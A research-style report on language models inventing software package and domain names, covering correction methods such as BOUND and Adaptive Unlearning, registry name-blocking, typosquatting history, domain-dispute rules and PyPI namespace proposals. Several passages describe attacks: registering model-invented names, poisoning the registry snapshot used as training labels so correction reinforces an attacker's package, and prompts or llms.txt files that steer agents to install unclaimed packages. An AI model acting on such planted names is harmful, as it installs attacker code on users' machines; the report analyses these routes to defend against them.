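Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave BOUND a harder test. After each edit on 50 prompts, they tried the model on 409 to 934 prompts that were not used for the edit, depending on the model. Most of the improvement carried over to these other tasks. The average invented share fell from 44.2% to 15.3% on them, compared with a fall from 44.6% to 9.0% on the prompts used for the edit.

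Much less of the improvement carried over when Liu, Zhao and colleagues changed the form of the request. BOUND had learned from prompts that asked for a list of packages. When the researchers asked for install commands instead, the share of package names that were invented fell from 33.4% to 22.0%. When they asked for working code, which is closest to what coding agents produce, it fell only from 26.2% to 22.8%. They suggest that invented names in code often start with a wrong import statement, which the edit influences less directly.

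Neither study tested its method on a frontier model. BOUND's three models have 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues did not have the budget for full retraining at frontier scale. Both studies cover only Python. It is unclear whether a method that removes most of a small model's errors would work as well on a large model's errors, which are fewer and perhaps harder to remove.

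### What the correction costs

In the earlier experiments, fine-tuning made the models much worse at solving coding problems. DeepSeek-Coder solved 72.6% of the HumanEval problems before fine-tuning and 45.7% after, and CodeLlama dropped from 18.3% to 4.3%. When Liu and colleagues tried to evaluate the fine-tuned models on their own test, the models often failed to follow the required output format.

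The invented share can hide this kind of damage, since a model that recommends nothing gets a perfect score. Liu, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same 50 prompts that BOUND used, then asked it for install commands. It named no packages at all, real or invented. BOUND's training on valid names helps prevent this. Without that training, the share of answers with at least one real package fell from 82% to 15%.

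With all its parts in place, BOUND changed the three models' HumanEval scores only slightly, by between −1.4 and +0.6 points. Adaptive Unlearning raised the 7B model's average coding score by 1.6 points, but the 16B model's HumanEval score fell by 7.9 points, from 81.1% to 73.2%. This drop is partly hidden in the average of four benchmarks. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues suspect the cause is the larger model's design, which uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for any one token, so each part receives a patchy training signal. They did not test this.

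*LLM Ghostbusters* describes the method as surgical, which is fair for code but less so for ordinary instructions. The team measured how far the 7B model's predictions had moved from the original, with zero meaning no change. The shift was 0.08 for code and 1.42 for package recommendations, the method's target. For ordinary instructions it was 0.99, more than two thirds of the shift in the target area. Coding benchmarks cannot show whether the answers to ordinary instructions got better or worse.

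Methods that don't change the weights can also do harm. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tests one in which a second model from the same family takes over whenever the first is unsure of the next token. It worked better than retrieval for JavaScript, but 29% of the Rust programs that one DeepSeek model wrote with it contained syntax errors.

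Correcting a model can make it less capable, but good methods have kept this loss small in dense models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is not a decisive objection. A provider would still have to measure the loss for each model, using more than coding tests.

### Registry poisoning

Adaptive Unlearning checks package names against a saved copy of PyPI's list, and anyone can add a name to PyPI. If a model invents a name and an attacker registers it before the trainers save their copy, the lookup labels the name valid. Training then reinforces the name's tokens instead of suppressing them, and the model becomes more likely to recommend the attacker's package.

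Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that nothing in the loop would reveal it. Their remedy is to take the labels from a registry snapshot that someone has audited for such registrations.

Even a small number of wrong labels could matter a great deal. In Churilov's sample, only about 1% of the invented names were registered within about six months. A correction that suppressed the other 99% would produce a very low invented share. But unregistered names cause no harm beyond a failed command, and the training would have reinforced the only names that could do more. The usual measure would also miss the problem, because it relies on the same list and would count a name registered by an attacker as valid.

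The danger is limited if the trainers saved their list before the attacker registered the name, because the model has then already learned to avoid it. BOUND therefore counts a package as valid only if it had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. This has little downside, because a model that writes the name of a later package is guessing, even if the guess matches a real package. The rule doesn't protect against malicious packages older than the cutoff, which for a new model can include packages that attackers registered under names invented by earlier models.

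An audit would have to find those, which would be hard. Most of the registrations that Churilov found could be either honest projects or attacks that had not started yet. A package can also be harmless on the day of the audit and turn malicious in a later release. Trainers could leave doubtful names out of the labels, but then the model would keep inventing them.

The list can also be wrong without an attacker. Python's standard modules, such as `os` and `json`, are not on PyPI because they come with the language. If the list were taken straight from the registry, they would count as invented names, and a model trained on it would learn to avoid good code. Adding the standard modules to the list easily prevents this.

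### Adoption, and names the model did not invent

Spracklen's team shared its original findings with OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, according to eeNews Europe. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek still invented names in Churilov's 2026 tests, so any changes those companies made did not eliminate the problem. The benchmarks that providers compete on give them little reason to fix this, since a model that declines to name a package scores no better than one that invents one.

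A provider that corrects its model protects its own users, so the correction is worth making even if other providers don't follow. It does less to discourage attackers. Suppose five models have equal numbers of users and all invent the same name equally often. If one provider eliminates the error, the name still receives four fifths of its requests, and registering it is still free. Developers of open models also cannot recall or correct the copies that people have already downloaded. A correction may or may not carry over to a provider's next model.

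Even if every developer adopted these corrections, agents would still read names of nonexistent packages in files, as they did with `react-codeshift`. Some companies publish instructions for AI agents on their websites in a file called llms.txt. In August 2026, researchers found that some of these files named packages that nobody had claimed. An agent that tries to install one of these packages has correctly copied the name from the company's own website, where there is good reason to trust it.

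Models are not good at resisting instructions to install and use a package that does not exist. The tests of the eight small models included prompts with such instructions. Mistral 7B had the lowest overall rate of invented packages on ordinary prompts, between 8% and 25% depending on the language, but its rate rose to between 47% and 77% when the prompt contained a false name. Retrieval and self-checking helped most, but in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and language, more than 30% of the packages were still invented even with the best method.

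PackMonitor's filter would reject an unregistered package name from an llms.txt file, but only until an attacker registered the name and the filter's list was next updated. The company that publishes the file can fix the error for every agent at once by correcting the file or registering the package itself.

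## Blocking, holding or redirecting names in advance

Defenders have several ways to act before an attacker registers an unclaimed name. A registry can block the name so that nobody can register it. A defender can register the name and hold it, which is called defensive registration. Whoever controls the name can also redirect requests for it to what the user wanted. A weaker option is to leave the name free, watch it and react when somebody registers it.

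People who talk of "reserving" a name may mean blocking, holding or redirecting it, but the effects differ:

| Act | Who can do it | What a request for the name gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The registry | "Not found" |
| Holding | Whoever registers the name first | Whatever the holder puts there, often an empty page or package |
| Redirecting | The registry or the holder | The site or package the user probably wanted |
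| Watching | Anyone | "Not found" until someone registers the name, then whatever that person puts there |

A blocked name has no owner who could sell it, let it lapse or lose control of the account behind it. These risks remain when someone holds the name, so its safety depends on the holder.

### How brand owners dealt with misspelled domains

Squatters were registering misspelled web domains by 1999, so brand owners have long faced this choice. In *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting* (2010), Moore and Edelman studied misspellings of 3,264 popular .com sites. They searched the nearly 81 million .com domains then in existence for every string within two edits of each site's name, where an edit adds, drops or replaces a character or swaps two neighbours. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that about 938,000 of the matches were misspellings of the popular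 sites, or around 280 per site.

Their crawler visited 285,000 of these domains and identified the purpose of about 93,000. Of those, about 80% showed advertisements. Only 4,133, or 4.4%, shared the real site's name servers (the machines browsers use to find where a domain leads), which suggests that the brand owned them. Another 4,629 led to the right site through other name servers. If brands owned all of those too, their share would be 9.4%.

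In *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes*, Agten, Joosen and colleagues checked 28,179 possible misspellings of the 500 most popular sites' domain names every day from April to October 2013. Squatters were exploiting misspellings of 477 sites, most often to show advertisements, while the owners of 344 sites held none. Bank of America held some misspellings of its name, but squatters had 46 others, about as many as they had for two Indian banks that held none.

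Smaller sites protect themselves even less. Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues (2014), in *The Long “Taile” of Typosquatting Domain Names*, collected 4.7 million registered .com domains, each one edit away from the name of one of the million most popular sites. They checked samples of 1,000 by hand and found that the original site's owner held 54 of the domains in the sample for the 10,000 most popular sites, but only 12 in the sample for sites ranked below 250,000. Most people who publish packages are more like the owners of those smaller sites than like a large company such as Bank of America.

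Brands still hold around a twentieth of the registered variants of their domain names, fifteen years after Moore and Edelman's study. Adjibi, Avgeditis and colleagues (2025), in *The Guardians of Name Street*, generated 146 million variants of the domains of the 500 largest US companies. Someone had registered 402,934 of them, and the companies held at least 19,523, or 4.8%. They held 38% of the registered copies of their names under other endings, such as .net instead of .com, but only 2% of the registered misspellings. The study covered 383 endings, far fewer than the number of ways to misspell a name.

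Companies seem to choose well among the names they could hold. Adjibi and colleagues used three years of query counts from a US internet provider that serves over 40 million devices to compare the domains companies held with variants that were still unregistered. The held domains drew a median of 78% to 94% of the queries, depending on which brand protection firm had chosen them. The comparison leaves out domains that squatters had already taken, so it doesn't show how many lost visitors the companies recovered.

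The firms also missed some names that drew many queries. A version of BlackRock's domain with one wrong character drew 95 million queries over three years, and anyone could have registered it for about $15 throughout that time. Adjibi and colleagues advise brand protection firms to look for such names in query records. A package registry could use its logs of failed requests in the same way.

Holding a domain also means renewing it for as long as people might type it. Szurdi and colleagues found that 49.5% of the misspelled domains that lapsed during a study period of about 16 months were registered again, compared with 28.5% of lapsed domains in a random sample. Agten and colleagues found that about three domains a week passed from squatters to legitimate owners, and about two went the other way.

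Some domain registries sell blocks to trademark owners. With a product such as GlobalBlock, the owner makes one purchase and all participating registries refuse that name to everyone else, so the owner doesn't have to register it separately under hundreds of endings. Blocks suit exact copies of a brand name, which are the kind companies already prefer to hold. They do much less against misspellings or a brand name joined to another word, because each of those is a different name.

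Invented domains are harder to hold in advance than misspellings because most of those in Unit 42's published cases join a brand to another word, and the possible combinations are unlimited. Adjibi and colleagues left out domains of this form for that reason. If Unit 42's figure of 250,000 unregistered invented domains is right, there are about 270 for each of the 913 brands. Almost 200 of the 500 largest US companies hold fewer than ten defensive domains each, so few brands are likely to register all of these domains.

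A brand could still register the few domains that models write most consistently. Models had produced 13 different URLs on a domain imitating a postal service's marketplace before a phisher registered it. The postal service could have kept the phisher from using any of them by registering that domain first.

### Names that package registries refuse

Blocking names in advance is more practical for packages than it has been for domains. A brand's name can be registered under hundreds of domain endings, but pip looks for packages only on PyPI by default. A single entry on PyPI's list of prohibited names therefore prevents attackers from using that name to reach people who keep pip's default settings.

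PyPI also normalizes names by ignoring capitalization and treating hyphens, underscores and full stops as equivalent, so an attacker cannot register a name that differs from an existing one only in these ways. npm refuses a new name that matches an existing one once punctuation is removed.

These rules already stop some of the names that models invent. In April 2026, Churilov disclosed the list of names that all five models had invented and asked which of them an outsider could register. PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could still register 41 of the Python names despite its prohibited list and normalization, but didn't identify those names.

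Churilov has since corrected the list, and 88 of the earlier version's 121 Python names remain. Even if all 41 open names are among them, PyPI had already closed the other 47, more than half of the 88.

npm did less well. Socket reviewed the JavaScript names and judged 12 of the 16 that are still on the list to be open. The other four are in a scope that the Ember project owns, so only Ember can publish under them. The similar-name rule does not appear to have stopped any of the 16.

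The two registries could close every name on the list by blocking at most 53 more. The list accounts for 42% of all mentions of invented names in Churilov's data, although some of those mentions are of names that are already closed. Few other measures are likely to achieve as much with so little work, provided the registries block the names before anyone registers them.

A stricter similarity rule, refusing every new name within one edit of a registered package's name, would block many of these names without any list. It would stop 54 of the 104 shared names. Those 54 account for 58% of the mentions of shared names. Five of them are npm names that Socket judged open, so npm's present rule allows them.

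The rule would also turn away honest developers, and Churilov did not measure how many. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so a short new name is quite likely to closely resemble an existing one by chance. Widening the rule to two edits would catch 81 of the 104 names, but Churilov considers a match at that distance almost meaningless in registries this large.

Similarity rules work best against typos, which change a character or two. Models often build invented names out of whole words from real package names. `google-protobuf` is seven characters longer than `protobuf`, and `react-codeshift` combines the names of two tools. A rule loose enough to catch names like these would also refuse a large share of the packages developers want to publish. To catch the 46 shared names that are neither close to a registered package's name nor inside someone's scope, a registry needs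 a list of those names.

npm also holds names itself after an attack, through the placeholders that it publishes in place of malicious packages. An install command for one of these names succeeds but delivers nothing harmful. npm had not done this everywhere. Two other names that the models in Churilov's tests suggested also had malware records, but their packages had only been unpublished, with no placeholder left behind. Nothing about a placeholder requires an attack to come first, so npm could use the same method for invented names that nobody has registered yet.

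### Sending the request to the right place

Brands that hold misspelled domains usually forward visitors to the real site. Across the web as a whole, however, Szurdi and colleagues found that under 2% of misspelled domains led to the site the user wanted.

Forwarding works for misspellings because the intended site is obvious. The intended project can also be obvious with code repositories, where the model often has to guess only the owner. The models that Spira and colleagues tested invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. They got the project name right, so a request for the invented address could be forwarded to the well-known project of that name.

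Spira and colleagues propose redirection as a countermeasure. ClawHub, a site where people publish add-ons for AI assistants, plans to reserve risky aliases. Attackers would be unable to take a reserved alias even if it led nowhere.

GitHub would need a rule for deciding where to redirect a wrong address. Many repositories share a name, and copies of a popular project often keep its name. If GitHub chose the repository with the most stars, an attacker could try to inflate a project's star count. The choice is even harder for an invented package. Someone who asks for `react-codeshift` might want jscodeshift or react-codemod, and a redirect to the wrong one would install software the user didn't want.

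Redirection also hides the mistake. A person or an agent that gets a "not found" message can tell that the name is wrong, but nobody has a reason to correct a name that works. People would copy it into instructions and scripts, as they did with `react-codeshift`, and whoever set up the redirect would have to maintain it indefinitely. If the holder gave up the name, an attacker could take it over and receive more requests than the invented name got at the start.

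A holder can avoid this by showing a notice with the correct name and letting the visitor continue. Few domain owners do so. In the study by Agten and colleagues, pages with a notice about the typing mistake or a link to the right site made up 0.29% of visits to misspelled domains, compared with 5.37% for pages that forwarded visitors or showed them the real site. A package registry could put a similar notice in its error message, which would help the user without installing anything.

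Sometimes the owner can make the model's false claim true. In 2025, ChatGPT wrongly told users that Soundslice, a website for learning music, had a certain feature, so the company built it. This helped users and presumably Soundslice, but it didn't prevent an attack, since no outsider could have added a feature to the company's site.

The same is true of many invented web addresses. In Unit 42's test, 49.7% of the dead URLs were made-up pages on domains that existed. The owner of such a domain can redirect visitors from the made-up pages to a useful one, and might gain customers. But redirection improves security only when an outsider could otherwise take the name, and a squatter could not have claimed these pages.

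### Watching a name and reacting

When someone registers a domain on Unit 42's watch list, an alert goes off and Unit 42's system checks the domain's owner and content. If the brand registered the domain or the site is harmless, the system drops the domain from the list.

In the published cases, Unit 42 detected the fake postal marketplace on the day the phisher registered its domain, and the domain of the fake postal app within hours. But phishers had malicious content online within hours of registering a domain, and the marketplace phisher had prepared the site beforehand. The 18 to 51 days of warning that Unit 42 reports come before registration, when a defender could still register the domain first. A defender who only watches for the registration loses that time and has just a few hours to react.

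An alert also protects only the people whose software acts on it. Palo Alto Networks can block a domain for its own customers, but everyone else can still reach the site. A registry that monitors its own names can inspect or remove a package for all users.

Package registries could probably manage the work of checking packages registered under invented names. In Churilov's data, people registered only about one of the invented names a week, so someone could read the code of each new package on the day it appeared. They would also have to check later versions.

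### Objections to acting in advance

The most common objection is that no list of invented names can be complete. Churilov cites the earlier finding by Spracklen and colleagues that 81% of distinct invented names came from only one model. The five newer models overlap only slightly more. When the invented names from any two of them are combined, on average only about 22% of the names come from both. A list drawn from one company's model will therefore miss most of the names another company's model invents, and new models will add names that are on no list.

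This is a good argument against relying on lists alone, but a weak one against making them. The names that come up most often are also the easiest to find and the most useful to an attacker. A registry can block a few dozen names without renewing anything, unlike a brand owner who has to buy 280 misspellings. The burden falls mainly on honest developers who want one of the names. Such developers may have made most of the 25 registrations in Churilov's data, and a block would have prevented all 25.

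A list of names to protect could also guide attackers. Churilov's accidental experiment showed no sign that publishing names led to registrations, though it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. An attacker gains little from learning which names PyPI has blocked, beyond the idea of trying them on another registry. But anyone can still register the names on a watch list, so its maintainer has good reason to keep it private. Churilov no longer publishes invented names that an outsider could register.

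Large-scale holding by private defenders is the hardest to justify. Someone who registers thousands of invented names to protect strangers is doing what a squatter does, and npm's policy forbids it. Other people cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker, because an attacker can also describe a package as a name reservation.

Even a well-meaning private holder poses a risk, because it receives install requests from people who think they are getting something else. The holder might later sell the names, or an attacker might break into the account and take them all. A registry can avoid both dangers by blocking the names itself. If the registry is slow or unwilling and a private defender has to act first, the defender could hand the names over to the registry afterwards. Until then, an honest developer who wants one of the names has to get it from the holder.

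## Rules for taking a name back from a squatter

If nobody blocked or held a name in time, the remaining option is to take it from whoever registered it. Domains and package names both go to the first person who asks, so each system needs rules for when that person must give a name up. The domain rules date from 1999 and protect trademark owners. Package registries look mainly at what the holder has published under the name.

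### Remedies for domains

Cybersquatting means registering a domain to profit from someone else's trademark. The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999 lets trademark owners sue over it in the US. The owner of a distinctive mark has to show that someone registered, sold or used a domain identical or confusingly similar to it, with "a bad faith intent to profit". Courts can consider nine listed factors, including false contact details, an offer to sell an unused domain to the mark's owner, and a habit of collecting domains that resemble other people's marks. Holders who had reasonable grounds to think their use was lawful are not liable.

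Another section of the U.S. Code lets the owner ask for $1,000 to $100,000 per domain instead of proving actual losses. An owner who can't find the squatter can sue the domain itself in the U.S. district where its registrar (the company that sold it) or registry is located. In that case the owner can win the domain but no money.

In October 1999, about a month before the Act became law, ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, approved a cheaper procedure that works without a court. Everyone who registers a .com, .net or .org domain accepts it as part of the contract. Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999), or UDRP, a complainant must prove three things to a panel:

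1. The domain is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the domain.
3. The holder registered the domain in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

Examples of bad faith include registering a domain mainly to sell it to the mark's owner at a profit, and attracting visitors for commercial gain by confusing them about who runs the site. A holder can answer that they ran an honest business under the name before the dispute began, or that they make fair, noncommercial use of it. The panel can cancel the registration or transfer it to the complainant, but it can't award damages. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision, and takes no action if the holder goes to court in that time.

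The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, is the busiest provider of UDRP panels. It charges $1,500 for a complaint about up to five domains with one panelist, and $4,000 with three. Murphy (2026) reports in *WIPO doubles the speed of UDRP cases* that a case usually takes roughly 60 days from filing to decision. In March 2026, WIPO began offering a decision within one month for $4,000. The domain holder still has 20 days to respond, and can end the fast track by asking for a three-member panel.

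WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, slightly more than the 6,192 in 2023, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that decisions by all five UDRP providers covered 13,739 domains that year.

Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS) has existed since 2013. ICANN's *About Uniform Rapid Suspension System (URS)* describes it as a cheaper and quicker route for clear-cut cases. Once a complaint passes an initial check, the registry has 24 hours to lock the domain. The holder then can't transfer it, but the website stays up until an examiner decides. GigaLaw's *What is the Uniform Rapid Suspension System (URS)?* (2015) explains that the complainant needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the UDRP's.

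Winning a URS case brings only a temporary suspension. CircleID's *The URS Also Applies to These Top Level Domains* (2017) cites this weak remedy and the high burden of proof as reasons trademark owners rarely used the procedure. ICANN created the URS for the hundreds of new domain endings that began to open in 2013, and CircleID (2018) notes that it was not intended for older ones such as .com.

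For the same new endings, ICANN introduced the Trademark Clearinghouse, which verifies trademarks. When a new ending opens, the owners of verified marks can register matching domains before the public. WIPO expected ICANN to take applications for another round of endings between April and August 2026, so owners should get this chance again. However, the early right covers only exact matches, while models tend to invent domains that add a word to the brand.

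### Remedies for packages

Langa's policy for PyPI, which the Python Software Foundation's packaging group accepted in March 2018, treats abandoned projects differently from invalid ones. A project is abandoned if it has had no release for twelve months, its home page shows no activity, and its owner doesn't respond. The maintainers try to reach the owner at least three times and give up after six weeks. The type checker mypy got its name back this way from an old, inactive project whose owner had answered no emails.

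Someone who wants an abandoned name for a different project has to meet further conditions. The new project must already exist and be notable, another name must be unworkable, and download figures must show that nobody uses the old package. An invented name could fail this last condition, because if models keep recommending it, mistaken installations will make the package look as if people use it.

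PyPI never reassigns a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach, so an attacker who answers emails can block a transfer. PyPI's maintainers can still remove the package if it is invalid, whether or not anyone else has a claim to the name. Grounds for removal include malware, spam, deliberately obscured code and name squatting, which PyPI defines as publishing a package that is empty or has no functionality.

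On npm, a package counts as squatted if it has "no genuine function", and a package's long inactivity is not grounds for a dispute. A company or open-source project can ask for a name that people might confuse with its own, even without a trademark. npm may refuse a valid claim if handing over the name would endanger the people who install the package. Separate rules cover malware. Security researchers sometimes publish attack tools for honest reasons. npm's *Dual-Use Content Policy* requires them to declare such packages, but a declaration doesn't excuse malicious code.

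An empty package therefore breaks the rules of both registries, even if a defender published it to keep an attacker out. *PyPI as a Project repository vs. Name registry*, a discussion among Python developers, includes a proposal to let people reserve misspellings of popular projects with empty packages. PyPI's published policy has no such exception.

An attacker can get around the ban on empty packages by adding a little working code. An earlier version of npm's rules required some functionality: "It can be silly, but it can't be nothing." The rules against empty and malicious packages clearly cover only three of the 25 registrations in Churilov's data. They can't separate honest projects from packages registered for a later attack among the other 22.

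gem.coop's *name disputes policy* (2026), for a registry of Ruby packages, bans both reserving names and trading in reserved names. It allows the registry to remove or rename squatted packages at any time without notice. The registry can therefore act faster, but honest publishers have to trust its judgment.

### Three names that test the rules

The domain rules work best for names like the one in Unit 42's banking case, which joined a bank's name to the word "business". A bank that owns a trademark in its name can complain under the UDRP. Adding "business" hardly reduces the confusion, since banks run separate sites for business customers. A page that steals passwords serves no legitimate interest, and using the bank's name to lure visitors there is a clear example of bad faith. The bank doesn't have to show that the attacker got the name from a model.

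Unit 42 reports that the phishing campaign on this domain ran for nearly a year. The domain later became available and someone registered it again. If the bank had won a transfer, it could have kept the domain as long as it paid the renewal fee, whereas a cancellation would have allowed another attacker to register it.

The bank would have a harder case if it noticed the domain before any site appeared there. An empty domain breaks no rule by itself. The UDRP requires bad faith in both registration and use, although panels can infer it from circumstances such as an offer to sell the domain. Under the 1999 Act, registering the domain is enough if the bank can prove that the holder intended to profit from the bank's mark.

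The UDRP and the 1999 Act cover only domains, so neither helps with `react-codeshift`, the package name that blends jscodeshift and react-codemod. The developers of either real tool could file a dispute with npm, arguing that users might confuse the names. But their claims are about equally good, and whoever received the name would also receive requests meant for the other tool. In such a case, npm could reasonably take the package down and give the name to neither.

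On PyPI, the developers of the two tools would have no claim to a blended name. PyPI's maintainers don't settle disputes between active projects, even when a stranger has taken the exact name of a well-known project outside the index. Bad faith doesn't matter unless it shows in the package. An attacker could copy a working tool, publish it under the blended name and add malware in a later release. Until that release, the maintainers would have little reason to act unless the copy infringed a licence or trademark.

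The largest gap in these rules concerns generic invented names. Unit 42 gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant tells a developer to send build notifications to a service that doesn't exist. An attacker who registered the domain could collect the developer's data and passwords. Because no company runs the service, no one owns a trademark in its name, and no one can bring a UDRP complaint. That includes the developer, who is the victim, and the company whose model invented the name. The changes in ICANN's *Uniform Rapid Suspension System (“URS”)* (2026) concern intergovernmental organizations and would not fill this gap.

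Anyone can report an empty or malicious package with a generic name to the registry, but the holder can keep the name if the package works and does no harm. The holder of a harmless generic domain can keep it even if it is empty. Package names that can't be reclaimed may be common, since neither a one-edit similarity rule nor an owned scope covers 46 of Churilov's 104 shared names. Some of those may still blend the names of real projects, but nobody could take back the rest from the holder of a working, harmless package.

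### Speed

Lim, Sommese and colleagues, in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, measured how long phishing domains last. They collected 690,502 domains that blocklists had reported between July 2021 and October 2024. Based on the names and registration patterns, they judged that attackers had registered 66.1% of them for phishing. Most of the rest were legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. They dated each domain's disappearance by its last appearance in the lists of active domains that registries publish.

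| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content appears on an invented domain | Within hours of registration | Unit 42 |
| A blocklist detects a domain that an attacker registered | Median of 16.3 days after registration | Lim and colleagues |
| A phishing domain of any kind disappears | Average of 11.5 days after detection | Lim and colleagues |
| A phishing domain containing a brand name disappears | Average of 19.9 days after detection | Lim and colleagues |
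| A phishing domain with an altered brand name disappears | Average of 23 days after detection | Lim and colleagues |
| An examiner decides a URS case | About three weeks after filing | Murphy |
| A panel decides a UDRP case | About 30 days after filing if expedited, otherwise about 60 | Murphy |

For domains that imitate a brand, the averages of 19.9 and 23 days are a better guide than 11.5. Both are still much shorter than an ordinary UDRP case, so most phishing domains are gone before a panel could rule. Against phishing, the UDRP mainly serves to decide who holds the name afterwards.

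The averages don't show exactly how long victims were at risk. A hosting company can take down a site while its domain stays on the registry's list, and browsers that use a blocklist warn users as soon as the domain is added to it. But much of the harm comes before the domain is blocklisted. Lim and colleagues cite previous research in which 75% of victims reached the phishing site before then.

Taking a name back late may be worth more when a model invented the name than when phishers spread it by email. Emailed links get most of their visitors early, whereas a model can keep sending people to the same invented domain for months. Suppose it sends the same number of people every day for a year. If a blocklist detects the domain after 16 days, the brand files a UDRP complaint at once, and the transfer takes effect 74 days later, the attacker receives about a quarter of the year's visitors.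 The brand receives the rest if the complaint succeeds and the model doesn't change.

For packages, the quickest remedy is removal for malware, because the registry controls the name and can act without waiting for a dispute between two parties. PyPI's policy sets no deadline for these removals. The six weeks PyPI allows for contacting an owner apply to abandoned names, not to dangerous packages.

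### Whether slow rules still deter

Even a slow remedy could discourage squatting, because people have less reason to register a name they expect to lose. The Senate bill in the Congressional Record (1999) set out "to deter cyberpiracy and cybersquatting" as well as to provide remedies. The argument makes sense for squatters who hope to sell a domain to a brand or earn money from advertisements on it for years, because they have to hold the domain for a long time and often have to deal with buyers or advertisers who can identify them.

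A phisher needs a domain for only a few days and can register it under a false name. If the trademark owner can't find the phisher, the threat of $100,000 in damages does little to deter them. A .top domain costs about $1, which is all the holder can lose in a UDRP case, while the complainant pays WIPO at least $1,500 to file one.

The chance of facing a complaint is also low. Lim and colleagues found brand names in 247,699 of the phishing domains, or roughly 76,000 a year. All UDRP decisions in 2025 covered 13,739 domains. Even if every one of those had been a phishing domain, that would be fewer than one in five of the brand-name phishing domains expected in a year at that rate.

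Moore and Edelman's estimate of misspelled .com domains showed that squatting continued about ten years after the rules began. But nobody knows how many of these domains there would have been without the rules, so the estimate doesn't show that the rules failed to deter anyone. WIPO's record caseload doesn't show this either, because it could reflect more squatting or more determined trademark owners.

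There is better evidence that attackers respond to price. Freenom gave away domains under endings such as .tk and .ml until early 2023. Lim and colleagues counted 19,799 domains that attackers registered under those two endings in 2022, 2,328 in 2023, and 57 in the first ten months of 2024.

Some of those attackers probably went elsewhere. Phishing domains under .top and .shop, two cheap endings, increased by 9,842 between 2022 and 2023, which would offset more than half of the first year's fall. Lim and colleagues point to a rise under China's .cn in 2024, but .cn had even more phishing domains in 2022, when Freenom's domains were still free. The number of phishing domains across the ten endings that phishers used most fell by 28% from 2022 to 2023. Freenom's decision can't explain all of that fall, because phishing domains under .com decreased too.

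Registering a package name is still free, and neither PyPI nor npm fines people who misuse one. An attacker who loses a package can upload another under a new name, but needs a new account if the registry has closed the old one. After Koi Security exposed the PhantomRaven campaign, Endor Labs found dozens more packages by the same attacker.

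## Namespaces that tie a name to a proven owner

Blocking, holding and reclaiming deal with names one at a time, whereas a namespace covers an unlimited number of names. The registry reserves every name that begins with a certain string for one owner and refuses uploads under those names from anyone else, so nobody has to predict which of them models will invent. A request for a name the owner hasn't published returns "not found".

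### How registries assign namespaces

npm calls its namespaces scopes. Lev and Potiuk (2024), in *PEP 752*, explain that every user or organization that signs up gets the scope matching its name, so Google publishes its storage package as `@google-cloud/storage`. A scope shows which account published a package, but it doesn't prove who is behind the account.

Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires stronger proof. Each package name begins with a reversed domain name, such as `com.example`, and the publisher must first show control of that domain by adding a code to its public DNS records. Developers without a domain can use their account on a code-hosting site instead. In a forum discussion of *PEP 752*, a Python developer objected to using domains as evidence of identity because owners have to renew them every year and a lapsed domain can pass to someone else.

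NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, lets owners reserve a prefix within ordinary package names. It then rejects new packages with that prefix from anyone else, but packages that already used the prefix can continue. Lev and Potiuk chose NuGet's approach for PyPI because it requires no changes to programs that install packages, whereas npm's scopes forced every such program to handle a new kind of name.

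| Registry | Form of the name | How an owner gets the namespace | Names outside any namespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `@owner/name` | Signs up under that name | Allowed |
| Maven Central | Reversed domain, then name | Proves control of the domain or a code-hosting account | Not allowed |
| NuGet | `Prefix.Name` | Applies to the registry | Allowed |
| PyPI (proposed) | `prefix-name` | Applies as an organization | Allowed |

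On npm, NuGet and PyPI, if a model leaves out the scope or prefix, anyone can register the resulting name unless it is already taken. On Maven Central, an attacker could still claim an invented name if the model also invented a domain that nobody has registered.

### The two proposals for PyPI

Python's developers discuss major changes in numbered documents called Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs). PEP 752 defines how reserved prefixes would work on any Python registry, and PEP 755 sets out who could have one on PyPI.

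Under PEP 752, an organization that holds the prefix `foo` owns the name `foo` and every name beginning with `foo-`, but not `foobar`. If an outsider tries to create a package under one of those names, the upload fails. Packages that outsiders published earlier would stay, and the proposal would rely on PyPI's existing rules to remove malicious ones.

The holder could also leave a prefix open to everyone. This would suit projects such as the web framework Django, whose volunteers publish extensions with names that by convention begin with `django-`. But an open prefix does almost nothing against invented names, because attackers can still publish under it. A registry could also hold a prefix itself and keep that hidden from the public. PyPI could do this to block a whole family of invented names without revealing which ones models produce.

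The official extensions to Apache Airflow, a tool for running data workflows, all have names that begin with `apache-airflow-providers-`. Airflow's maintainers found that they couldn't publish a new one under the name they had chosen. Participants in the *PEP 752* discussion concluded that someone who had reported the unclaimed name as a security problem had probably uploaded a test package under it. PyPI had removed the package, and neither the uploader nor Airflow could then use the name, so the maintainers had to file a claim under PyPI's name policy. If Airflow had reserved the prefix, PyPI would have rejected the test upload.

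Prefixes help less when an owner's names don't follow a common pattern. Another participant found 1,272 empty packages on PyPI that existed only to reserve names for one company, and doubted that a prefix would have helped, because the company had not followed a suitable naming pattern. A developer pointed out in another *PEP 752* thread that Google owns hundreds of PyPI packages under many naming conventions. Reserving `google-cloud-` would not cover an invented name like `google-protobuf`, so Google would have to reserve all of `google-`, where other people may already have packages.

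*PEP 755* (Lev, 2024) proposes that only organizations be allowed to apply for a prefix on PyPI. The prefix should be longer than three characters, clearly identify its owner and not be a common word such as "tool". The applicant should normally be using the prefix already and have evidence that leaving it open to others could confuse or harm people. PyPI would review applications from paying organizations first, and these organizations could get a prefix before publishing anything under it. A community project would have to be large and popular, with many packages.

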